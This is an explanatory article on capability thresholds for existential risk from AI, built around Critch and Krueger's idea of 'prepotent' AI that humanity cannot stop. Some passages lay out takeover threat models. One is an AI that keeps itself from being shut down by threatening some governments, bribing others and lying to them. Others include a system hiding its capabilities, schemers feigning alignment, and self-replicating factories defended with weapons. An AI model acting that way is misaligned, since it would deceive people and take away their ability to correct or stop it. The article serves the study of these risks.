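# Capability thresholds for existential concern about advanced AI systems

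## What a capability threshold is and why existential risk calls for one

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which people start to treat an AI system as a different order of danger. Below the threshold, the usual routine for hazardous products works well enough. If a driver-assistance system brakes too late and causes crashes, investigators find the fault, the manufacturer recalls the cars, and the next version brakes sooner. That routine breaks down above the threshold, because the first serious accident could leave nobody alive to investigate it, or nobody with the power to correct anything. The question is which abilities, and at what level, would make such an accident possible.

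People need capability thresholds to make practical decisions. Anyone who follows the field has to decide when to start worrying. Developers and governments have to decide when a system needs safeguards before anyone may use it, and several AI companies have published policies that include thresholds of this kind. Research funders have to choose problems years before the systems that would raise them exist. These decisions don't all require the same threshold. A threshold for safeguards is useless unless evaluators can test whether a model has crossed it, while a funder can work with one that nobody yet knows how to measure.

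Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) tried to describe the capability threshold with human survival as the outcome at stake. Their paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examines how technical AI research could lower the chance of human extinction. For each of twenty-nine research directions, it gives a scenario in which the work might help and notes side effects that might do harm. In the preface, they wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the paper that year, Critch suggested testing this by reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda by Dario Amodei and others, while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous, and the agenda reads perfectly well that way.

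In their 2020 report, Critch and Krueger supply a vocabulary and conditional arguments about what would follow if a system had certain abilities. They do not argue that AI is likely to cause extinction. Critch wanted the report to be usable both by readers who put the chance at 30 percent and by readers who put it at 1 percent. They held that the AI deployments of 2020 posed no existential risk, because the systems were too limited in what they could do and in where people used them. They therefore had to describe a threshold without an existing example.

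### The broad and the narrow sense of existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by scope (how many people they reach) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). A stolen car is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition includes disasters that humanity survives, but only if the damage is permanent. Bostrom counted a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover, but an empire that could never fall could count as an existential risk.

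The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk more briefly, as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes this definition along with Ord's caveat that "humanity" is not meant to exclude other animals or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*. In *The precipice*, Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock humanity into: a world without humans, a world in which civilization has collapsed and cannot recover, or a dystopia with no way out.

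Critch and Krueger use "existential risk" to refer only to human extinction. They chose this meaning for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability", since extinction is a fairly definite event and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that people argue far more about which outcomes are as bad as extinction than about what extinction is. He did not want people who work against, say, a permanent totalitarian regime to split over whether their problem qualifies, so he preferred a separate term, "societal scale risk", for very large harms that may or may not be as bad. He also thought that computer scientists strongly dislike vagueness and could grasp the question "are humans there or not?"

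*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines AI existential safety as the prevention of risks at least comparable to extinction in moral significance. Readers who weigh suffering or freedom differently will disagree about which risks meet that definition.

Still, the narrow sense can put the catastrophe in the wrong place. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, with surveillance so complete that nobody can rebel or escape. After thousands of years, a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. On the extinction-only definition, the catastrophe is the volcano, although most of what was worth having was lost when the regime took power. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe, but it runs into trouble if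 the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. The loss of potential is then not certain to be permanent, and calling it a catastrophe looks odd if people do eventually get out. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead propose counting any event that destroys a large fraction of the *expected* value of the future. This handles partial losses, but it requires probabilities for the far future and some view of what is valuable in it.

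The regime example is plausible for AI. If a system took control and kept people alive in permanent captivity, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions but not under Critch and Krueger's. The difference matters less in practice, because the central threshold in the 2020 report is the loss of human control, which comes before extinction and would also cover captivity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means. The broad sense of "existential risk" remains the usual one, and "extinction" is the unambiguous word for what Critch and Krueger mean.

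On either definition, the threshold has to come before the accident. Bostrom points out that people learned to handle fires, epidemics and reactor failures by trial and error, but nobody can learn that way from an event that happens only once. He also insists that risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists have since ruled this out, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not yet rule it out. People who set a capability threshold must similarly decide before they can rule out a catastrophe.

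History is not much help in estimating the odds either. Critch and Krueger offer a rough calculation for natural causes, based on humanity's survival through the last 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened in *n* trials as 1/(*n* + 2), which gives 1/102, a little under 1 percent, for the coming century. They call this estimate naive. It also can be made only by a species that has survived. They take the result as a reason to look to human activity as the more likely source of an extinction this century, but new technologies have no centuries-long safety record from which to estimate the risk.

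### What a system can do, what it tends to do and what comes of it

A threshold can refer to a system's *capabilities*, its *propensities*, or the *effects* of deploying it, and arguments about AI risk often conflate the three. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioral tendencies. A model that can instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so has the capability without the propensity. The paper also notes that harm generally does not follow directly from a model's outputs. It depends on how the system interacts with its surroundings, so the same output can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another.

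Measurements suggest that a model's capability is a poor guide to its tendencies. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models as agents under pressure with access to dangerous tools, found general capability to be "largely decoupled" from safety propensity, so smarter models were not inherently safer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capability profiles perform differently because their tendencies differ. Capability and tendency also require different mathematical models. In the usual model of capability, each test item has a single level of difficulty, and more capability never lowers the chance of success. For a tendency such as risk aversion, too little and too much can both be wrong. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each item a lower and an upper bound, and estimates where a model sits on a scale from −3 to +3.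 This approach includes the usual model of capability as a special case.

Most proposed thresholds concern capability, partly because a system can't do what it lacks the ability to do, whatever its inclinations. Tendencies also seem easier to change. In the *Battery* procedure, testers move a model along the scale using only a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes before a conversation begins. If a paragraph of text can shift a tendency, a threshold that rests on good tendencies alone looks fragile, especially for a system that others can copy or instruct differently. But the case for capability thresholds weakens as systems improve, because a threshold that every leading system has crossed can't be used to tell which of them are more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect tendencies to matter more as lack of ability stops preventing dangerous behavior.

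Regulators have started to consider more than capability. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, lists propensities, affordances and effects alongside capabilities. Affordances are roughly the tools and access that a deployment gives the system. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives a model's tendency to hallucinate as an example of a source of risk other than capability that the code requires developers to examine.

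Critch and Krueger define their main concept by an AI system's effect. They call a system *prepotent* if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. This is close to what people fear, but it is very hard to test, since the only direct test would be to deploy the system. In practice, evaluators have to use capabilities that would make such an effect possible as proxies, and the value of those proxies depends largely on how the capabilities relate to the effect.

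### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Suppose someone wants to get into a locked house. Having the key is *sufficient* but not *necessary*, because they could also break a window. Being at the house is necessary but not sufficient, because they still need a way in. A guard who looks only for stolen keys will miss a burglar who breaks a window, but one who raises the alarm for everyone in the street will soon be ignored.

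Much of the older writing on AI risk focused on *superintelligence*, Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and scientific creativity. Critch and Krueger grant that such a system would plausibly be sufficient to threaten human survival, but they deny that it is necessary, because a system might need only some of those abilities. They therefore look for smaller sets of abilities, any one of which might be enough, and call them "minimum viable existential risks". If they are right, a policy that takes effect only at superintelligence could easily come too late.

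No capability causes harm by itself. Somebody has to deploy the system or fail to contain it, and either the system has to tend toward the harmful use or a person has to direct it there. When people call a capability sufficient for existential risk, they usually mean that it would be enough under conditions that nobody can confidently rule out. This is a weaker claim than logical sufficiency, but it may be all that a decision about safeguards requires.

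A developer who finds that a system meets a sufficient condition has reason to halt, while a necessary condition gives people reason to relax for as long as the system lacks it. But someone has to show that the ability is absent, and a model that fails a test may only have needed a better prompt or better tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. And if there are several separate routes to catastrophe, as Critch and Krueger think, any assurance of safety has to cover every route, including those nobody has thought of.

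### Two early warnings

The worry about losing control of machines is about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing (1951) expected that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In this passage, which Critch and Krueger quote, Turing moves from intelligence to control in a few sentences. He implies a threshold based on comparing machine and human intellect, as does the later literature on superintelligence.

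Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought the danger could come much earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, learning programs for checkers could beat the person who had programmed them, though they remained clumsy in the endgame. Nobody would have called these programs more intelligent than people, but their makers no longer fully controlled them. Wiener worried that a machine could finish its task long before anyone understood how it had done so, when criticism would be too late to help, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may already have hit the wall.

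An off switch does not solve this, because the people who could stop a machine may not learn in time that they should. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because nothing tells him where his limbs are. He gave the example of a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

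Wiener's threshold therefore depends on both the machine and the people who oversee it. A dull but fast system might cross it when a brilliant but slow one would not, and the threshold would move if people got better at monitoring. But it doesn't account for the scale of the harm. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output makes so many unsalable bottles that it ruins its owner's business before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nobody intervenes in time, but the damage is limited to one business. To endanger the species, a process that nobody can stop must also be enormous, and Critch and Krueger included both requirements in their definition.

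## Prepotent AI and change that humanity cannot stop

The word *prepotent*, which Critch and Krueger chose for AI that meets both requirements, means very powerful or predominant in ordinary English. In full, their definition counts an AI system or technology as prepotent, relative to humanity, if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat (for now, the Earth) in a way that satisfies both of these clauses:

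- The impact clause: the transformation would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- The unanimity clause: no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that it should end.

The group can be as large as the whole species, so a system in effect meets the unanimity clause only if a united humanity could not stop it. Critch gave the Future of Life Institute an example that satisfies only the impact clause. A robot salesman goes door to door covering every roof in cheap solar panels, until nobody needs fossil fuels and countries no longer depend on each other for energy. This would change geopolitics a great deal, but people could stop it by not answering the door. Conversely, a false rumor started by a chatbot might be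 impossible to erase, but it would hardly transform the Earth.

Altering the transformation does not count as stopping it. Suppose a system is covering the continents with factories, and people get it to build them in deserts instead of on farmland. This might save many lives, but the system is still prepotent because the factories keep spreading. Critch and Krueger give no rule for where alteration ends and stopping begins. If people could confine the factories to a few small sites, it would be reasonable to say they had stopped the transformation.

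Switching off an AI system may not be enough, because people have to stop the transformation it started. A system that sets off a runaway chemical change in the oceans and then shuts itself down is prepotent if nobody can halt the change. Oddly, under this definition a system can also do lasting damage without being prepotent, because people only need to be able to stop or reverse the change, not both. If a system strips away most of the world's topsoil before people switch it off, the soil may take centuries to recover, but the system was never prepotent, because people were able to stop it.

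Critch and Krueger define prepotent AI without mentioning intelligence, goals or plans. They use "AI system" to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. Neither the units nor their makers need to cooperate with each other, so all the self-driving cars in the world could count as one system. Critch also distinguishes AI systems, which people can count, from AI technology, which spreads across civilization. Developers might correctly judge that their one system is harmless, but other people could then copy it, modify it and use it everywhere.

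Many people associate irreversible loss of control with superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that if someone activated a superintelligent AI before solving alignment (getting AI to act in accordance with human values), nobody could ever regain control of it. Critch and Krueger note that Bostrom's arguments for a similar view seem to assume that the AI behaves roughly like a rational agent. They wanted a concept that works without that assumption.

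### Three abilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger think it is probably possible, in principle, to build a prepotent system. Humans came from random evolution and natural selection, and there is no obvious reason that process should have produced the greatest possible ability to control the physical environment. They name three abilities that might make a system prepotent, but don't claim the list is complete.

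The first is *technological autonomy*, the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new research and engineering. A system with this ability might build other AI systems that are prepotent, if whatever sets its priorities directs it to. It might also become prepotent itself by expanding its scientific and industrial activity until people could no longer contend with it. Critch's example is a small factory that makes more factories, invents its own materials and builds robots to mine for more. If it also built defenses, as countries do, it might aim nuclear weapons at people who wanted to stop it. Critch and Krueger compare humanity's position to that of other animals, which can't do anything about human industry. A species can lose its habitat this way without anyone wanting to take it away. But people, unlike other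 animals, might be able to see such a change coming and organize against it.

*Replication speed* would matter if AI systems could copy themselves and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilization to intervene. A virus can kill a large animal by taking its cells apart to make more viruses. It only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system, which is a narrow problem that doesn't require it to be smarter than the animal in any sense. Critch imagines an AI version in which tiny machines cover the Earth so fast that people suffocate from breathing in the machines or their exhaust. He said this seemed less plausible to him than technological autonomy, though he held no strong view and knew people who thought the opposite.

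*Social acumen* is the ability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, whether suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger's analogy is the Holocaust, which they say one person's highly influential use of language did much to bring about at a time of geopolitical unrest. This is good evidence that words can cause enormous harm, but weaker evidence that nobody could stop a system whose main strength was words. Other countries eventually defeated Hitler's regime by force, which did not require them to match his skill at persuasion.

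The case for sufficiency is not equally strong for all three. Critch and Krueger write that technological autonomy and social acumen *could* make a system prepotent, but that replication at the speed they describe *would*. The stronger claim is easy to defend because their description of replication already includes the outcome, with copies consuming the Earth's resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. An evaluator would still have to find out what speed that is. Technological autonomy is less certain to make a system unstoppable. A system could be the best scientist in the world and have no access to factories, or it could do research only when people asked for it. In the interview, Critch makes the weaker claim that all three are sufficient to pose a significant existential threat.

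### Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Prepotent AI is a narrower class than *transformative AI*, a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more detailed criteria, quoted in LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, is that AI systems could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology. This criterion is close to technological autonomy, but it doesn't require the AI to outperform the world's best experts working together.

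It is hard to say what would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds it far from obvious what such a comparison would mean for advances in AI. The impact clause has the same problem. Read literally, it is also stricter, since it requires as much change as humanity has made in its entire history, while a transformative system only has to match one revolution. Critch and Krueger probably did not intend the stricter reading, because they describe prepotent AI simply as transformative AI that is also unstoppable.

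The narrower class is *unsurvivable AI*, whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Critch gives the example of a technology that becomes unsurvivable in 2085, so the people alive then are doomed, although they may not die until later. The 2020 report mostly uses the name "misaligned prepotent AI". Critch told the interviewer that he preferred "unsurvivable" because calling extinction the point where misalignment begins is a value judgment. He said that some readers of the draft preferred the other name.

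| Class of system | What humanity may still be able to do after deployment |
|---|---|
| Transformative | Stop or reverse the transformation |
| Prepotent | Channel or direct the transformation, without being able to stop or reverse it |
| Unsurvivable | Nothing that would prevent human extinction |

Since every unsurvivable system is prepotent and every prepotent system is transformative, the world has to enter these conditions in a fixed order. If *T* stands for the time at which a system of each class is first in use, then

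*T*(transformative) ≤ *T*(prepotent) ≤ *T*(unsurvivable).

All three times are the same if somebody releases a system that is already unsurvivable, but they differ if the system changes class after its release. Critch and Krueger therefore use "deployment event" both for the release of a prepotent system and for the moment when a system already in use becomes prepotent. Humanity loses control in much the same way in both cases, though in the second nobody has to decide anything at that moment.

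A deployed AI system can become prepotent when someone else's work adds to its abilities. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, Group A runs an AI system that manages the development of machine-learning software online. The system lacks a key cognitive ability and isn't prepotent. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm, which Group A's system finds and uses to gain the missing ability. Neither group built a prepotent system, and safety reviewers looking at either group's work alone might have found nothing wrong.

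A system can also become prepotent without itself changing. Critch and Krueger describe how a war between humans might destroy resources or coordination, leaving people unable to control or survive a technology they could previously have handled. They discuss this as a way for a system to become unsurvivable, but it could just as well make one prepotent. Even a developer who tested the system thoroughly before release would have had no reason to test for the effects of a later war.

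### Testing the definition

Some of the most useful test cases involve little or no AI. Fossil fuels powered the industrial revolution and are changing the climate, so the fossil-fuel economy comes fairly close to satisfying the impact clause. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, point out that humans built the fossil-fuel industry but now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies interfere with regulation in many countries. That obstacle would disappear if everyone, including the people who run oil companies, agreed to stop burning fossil fuels. Critch says that humanity could still stop climate change if every human agreed to do so, which means that the fossil-fuel economy is not prepotent. He thinks that humanity could probably give up electricity too, though with much more difficulty.

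The internet is hard to shut down for a different reason. Critch and Krueger cite it as an example of a machine without an owner, so no single person or company has the authority to turn it off. Unanimity would solve this too, because everyone who runs a cable or a data center would disconnect it. But many people might die if the internet disappeared overnight, because hospitals and food suppliers rely on it.

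The unanimity clause should probably take account of the harm that stopping a system would cause, but it doesn't. Critch and Russell describe species of ants that feed on acacia trees and eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect the trees to survive. Suppose humanity came to depend on an AI-run food supply in the same way. People would be physically able to shut the system down, but they would then starve. It would be strange to say that humanity could stop this system. A sensible amendment would count people as able to stop a system only if enough of them would survive the attempt. On the web page for Critch and Krueger (2020), *ARCHES*, Critch describes prepotent AI more loosely, as transformative AI that is "impossible or very difficult" for coordinated humans to turn off. That wording would cover the food supply and might also cover electricity.

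Agreement helps less with a released pathogen, because people would also have to act to stop it spreading, and whether they could depends on the pathogen. Humanity eradicated smallpox through vaccination, and if everyone cooperated, people could end many outbreaks by staying apart until the infection died out. A pathogen that also lived in wild animals or in soil would be much harder to stop. Even such a pathogen would have to be far worse than any pandemic on record to satisfy the impact clause.

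If an AI system designed such a pathogen, somebody released it and the developers then deleted the system, it is unclear whether the system was prepotent. It was prepotent if the pathogen's effects count as effects of deploying the system. Critch and Krueger exclude hazardous technologies that AI helps people develop, such as new bioweapons, from their research agenda. They also leave open the closely related question of whether System A brings about an unsurvivable Earth if it builds System B and System B makes the Earth unsurvivable. They note that researchers must settle this question before making any scientific claim about what a system will not bring about. The question matters for their own list of abilities because a technologically autonomous system could be dangerous by building something else.

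Critch also considers a benevolent system that builds infrastructure worldwide to look after people's health and education, perhaps forever. If nobody can stop it, the system is prepotent but survivable, so the definition covers good transformations as well as bad ones. Some people might still object, either because they fear something they couldn't stop, and that fear could itself do harm, or because they think humanity ought to control its own future. Critch suspects that people who reflected long enough on human autonomy might decide that no unstoppable system could be aligned with human values. His main objection is that most ways of transforming the Earth would leave it unfit for humans, so anyone who tries to build the benevolent system and gets it wrong is likely to kill everyone. He concludes that people should never build prepotent AI, even to protect humanity from itself.

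A lasting ban on prepotent AI does not require an enforcer that humanity cannot stop. Inspectors and courts could enforce a treaty strictly, and if everyone on Earth changed their mind, they could still repeal the treaty and send the inspectors home. The ban would defeat itself only if people handed enforcement to an AI system that would carry on against the wishes of all humanity.

### An AI system that rules by persuasion

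The hardest case for the definition is a system with great social acumen. Critch imagines an AI that wins election to office with convincing speeches and then brokers deals between nations, until it is so involved in everyone's affairs that nobody can easily oppose it. When people try to organize against it, it threatens some and makes offers to others, and the opposition falls apart. This seems like exactly the sort of AI that the definition should cover. But the system keeps its power by preventing people from agreeing, and the unanimity clause assumes that everyone suddenly agrees. If they did, a few technicians could presumably walk into the data center and switch it off.

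Critch describes a system that nobody could coordinate for long enough to stop, even though everybody wanted it to stop. The clause likewise requires people to agree only that the transformation should end, not on what to do about it. Suppose that every government wants to disconnect the system on Monday. Over the weekend, the system privately tells each one that its neighbors plan to stay connected and take advantage of everyone who disconnects. On Monday, every government still wants the system gone, but none is willing to disconnect first.

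Whether this system is prepotent therefore depends on what happens after people agree, which the definition doesn't specify. The system loses if people trust each other for long enough to act, but it may well win if it can start influencing them again immediately. The first reading makes prepotence a question of physical power, while the second also counts power over people's relationships. Critch clearly has the second in mind, but it is harder to apply because someone has to judge how quickly a persuasive system could break up an agreement it did not foresee.

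The difference matters less if the system has already used its influence to gain control of physical resources. Critch and Krueger define social acumen in terms of nations giving up control of their resources. Once a system controls automated factories and weapons, people cannot take them back even if they firmly agree to. It is then prepotent on either reading. Before that point, sudden and lasting agreement would probably be enough to stop it, so social acumen is better understood as a way of becoming prepotent than as a form of prepotence.

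### Systems that people could stop but never do

Sudden unanimity never happens in practice. People disagree about whether a technology is harmful and who should bear the losses from giving it up, and some profit from it. An AI system that people could stop but never do could therefore cause as much damage as a prepotent one without meeting the definition.

Critch and Russell tell a story that comes close to this. Companies automate their management and then their engineering, until a group of them can mine, build, ship and manufacture without human involvement. The products are cheap and most people are better off at first. The harm arrives so gradually that nobody can start collective action, and by the time people are certain of the danger, the companies' facilities are too widespread, too secure and too necessary for anyone to shut down. In the best ending, people still manage to shut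 them down, but this causes decades of deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst, humanity goes to war with the companies or dies out before it can organize a defense. If the best ending is possible, then a united humanity could have stopped the companies all along, and they were never prepotent on the strict definition.

Critch and Krueger describe a similar category, *extinctive* AI, which would lead to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point until the end. They place it strictly between prepotent and unsurvivable AI, so an extinctive system is already prepotent. People can't stop the transformation, but they could steer it away from extinction and don't. Their diagram therefore still lacks a category for a system that people could have switched off, even if everyone dies because nobody did.

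Critch and Krueger also describe extinction of this kind as "willful", which doesn't fit a failure of coordination very well. If every country wants to survive but waits for the others to act first, nobody has chosen extinction. They set the extinctive class aside, partly because they suspect that prepotent systems are unsurvivable by default, which would leave little in between. This reason doesn't apply to systems that aren't prepotent.

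The gap is awkward because Critch thinks that most of the likeliest risks arise when nobody in particular is responsible. He could reply that stoppable systems don't always stay stoppable. While people argue, the companies in the story build more facilities and people come to rely on them more, so a failure to agree can end in prepotence. There is also a case for keeping "can't" and "won't" apart, because a treaty, a better regulator or a change of government might still save people who won't stop a system, but wouldn't help people who can't. A definition based on what people would actually do would require forecasting their politics, and the same system could become prepotent because of an election.

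Critch and Krueger can't keep politics out entirely, though, since they accept that a war could make a technology unsurvivable by destroying people's ability to coordinate. A graded measure might work better than a yes-or-no clause, because a system that could be stopped only by eight billion people acting together is, for most practical purposes, about as dangerous as one that nobody could stop. The measure would consider how many people have to cooperate to stop a system, how quickly they have to act and how much they would lose. Each household can refuse the solar-panel robot on its own and lose almost nothing. Shutting down the internet would take most of the people who run it and cause large losses, while no amount of cooperation could stop a prepotent system.

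### Whether prepotence is a capability

Prepotent AI, like transformative AI, is defined by its effects, but whether a system is prepotent also depends on what humanity can do. The same system might be harmless if people can still run farms and power stations without it, but prepotent if they have forgotten how. Tests of the model alone therefore cannot establish whether it is prepotent.

Prepotence also depends on what the system tends to do and what it has access to. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on the 2020 report, asks whether a superintelligence that isn't prepotent is a meaningful idea, and whether it could still be an existential risk. Under the definition, a superintelligent system that always stopped and undid its work when people asked it to would not be prepotent, however capable it was. It could still be an existential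 risk, because somebody might remove that tendency, or people might never agree to ask. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists access and capability as two of five conditions for existential risk from autonomous AI, along with autonomy, persistence and strategic competence.

Prepotence is not a capability in the usual sense, though technological autonomy and social acumen are. The concept therefore doesn't depend on how people build AI, and Critch and Krueger hoped it would remain useful even if the methods changed. Because prepotence is hard to test for, they call for a rigorous scientific theory of when a system is prepotent or might become so. They also warn that a system may hide what it can do. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because developers who discard every system that looks dangerous will still keep any dangerous ones that look safe.

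Because prepotence is relative, people can also make it less likely without changing the AI. Critch said that society is robust partly because it has lots of off switches, and that if half of humanity were destroyed, the other half would probably notice and respond. A city that can pump water and distribute food by hand can turn off the AI system that normally does both and still supply its residents.

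## From unstoppable change to human extinction

A prepotent system need not kill anyone. Its definition requires only a very large transformation that people cannot undo, so it takes a further argument to get from there to extinction. Critch and Krueger call theirs the Human Fragility Argument, and it rests on three premises:

1. Most possible states of the Earth would be unsurvivable for humans.
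2. Deploying a prepotent system moves the Earth into a new state, and people cannot move it back.
3. Unless people make a deliberate effort to keep the system safe, nothing selects the new state for human survival.

If all three are true, humans probably could not survive in the new state. The argument is about what happens by default, and Critch and Krueger accept that better and more coordinated safety work would lower the risk.

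They support the first premise by listing what the human body needs: oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and tolerable radiation, pressure and temperature, with few poisons in the air and water. Machines tolerate a much wider range of conditions and already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can go only if other machines keep them alive. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some of the Earth's past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now.

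Each way of making the Earth uninhabitable may be unlikely, but there are many of them. Suppose that people need ten conditions to survive, and that a prepotent system has a 10 percent chance of violating each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten conditions hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Humanity would then have about a 65 percent chance of dying out, even though each condition would probably hold.

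The chance of survival depends heavily on whether the conditions fail together. With the same 10 percent figures, it is 90 percent if they always fail together and zero if no two ever do, because then exactly one of them always fails. The truth is probably closer to the first case, because the conditions share causes. Enough heat to boil the oceans would also destroy the food supply, and a system that kept the air breathable for people's sake would probably protect the water too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against a similar mistake, multiplying the chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment as if they were independent.

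The 10 percent is also invented. At 1 percent per condition, still assuming independence, the chance of survival is 90 percent. Splitting "temperature" into "not too hot" and "not too cold" and giving each its own 10 percent would lower the calculated chance of survival without changing the actual risk. The calculation shows how small risks can add up, but it doesn't establish how large the total is.

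### What "most possible states" means

The first premise, that *most* states of the Earth are unsurvivable, depends on how the states are weighted. Critch and Krueger expect an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system to be deadly for the same reason that an arbitrarily generated planet would be. The premise is nearly certain if it refers to all physically possible planets. But the Earth's next state will develop from the present one, which has breathable air and farms, through the activity of a system that people built for some purpose. Using the premise for the Earths that such systems would actually produce would assume most of what needs to be proved.

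The fragility argument is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such reasoning to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists count the possible amino acid sequences, find that only a tiny fraction do anything useful, and conclude that evolution could never have found them. The count may be right, but the conclusion fails because natural selection does not pick sequences at random. Training doesn't pick AI systems at random either. Developers adjust a system repeatedly until it does what they want, and customers drop products that hurt them.

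This objection defeats the planet analogy, but it leaves open what training selects for. Carmakers and their customers selected heavily for speed, price and comfort, so car designs are far from random. Cars still warmed the planet, because carbon dioxide played no part in the selection. Developers can select an AI system for its behavior in tests and ordinary use, but they can't observe in advance how it will behave once it runs most of the world's industry. Behavior that humans can survive at that scale therefore has to come from generalization or from deliberate work on the problem.

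Much of the dispute over counting arguments concerns motives. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack the claim that, because so many different goals could lead a system to scheme, AI systems will probably become schemers, which pretend to be aligned while planning to escape and gain power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect systems trained by roughly current methods to have alien preferences and to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the related objection that their theory can't be tested against data. Critch and Krueger's argument requires neither scheming nor alien preferences, since a system without any goals could change the atmosphere, but it is about as hard to test because prepotence is so hard to test for.

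An alternative to random draws is to look at what happened in comparable cases. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collects sets of events that a takeover or extinction caused by superhuman AI might resemble, and uses them to set starting probabilities. On these priors, the expected degree of AI control over the world is much higher than the probability of human extinction. He calls the exercise rough and subjective, but the gap is a reason to doubt that unstoppable change leads almost automatically to extinction.

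### Whether so large a change must be deadly

The second premise is that the Earth enters a new state, but that state might not differ in the physical conditions people need to survive. Suppose that an AI system took over the decisions of every government and left the farms, the air and the oceans as they were. This would arguably be as significant as the industrial revolution, and people might be unable to reverse it, yet everyone could survive. If political changes of this kind satisfy the impact clause, prepotence does not imply any physical danger. Requiring physical changes would make the fragility argument stronger, but it would then apply to fewer systems.

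The impact clause uses humanity's transformation of the Earth as its benchmark, and that transformation left a planet that supports billions of people. But people transformed the Earth for their own benefit, and they have a reason to clean up the air they pollute because they have to breathe it, which doesn't apply to an automated factory.

Critch and Krueger reply that changes can be harmless at first and then compound. An industry that warms the Earth by a tenth of a degree a year hardly matters in its first year, but it adds ten degrees in a century. If the industry used ordinary technology, people would notice the trend and cut back, but they can't stop a prepotent system, so a mistake they could normally correct keeps growing. This reply is important, but it is slightly stronger than the definition supports. People may still be able to channel a prepotent system's effects into something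 less harmful, which would correct the mistake without stopping the system.

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, describes a small project that examined how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. His team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out, and looked for scenarios that would disprove it. Nuclear war probably would not kill everyone, even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could kill closer to 100 percent, but extinction would still require reaching the communities that isolated themselves.

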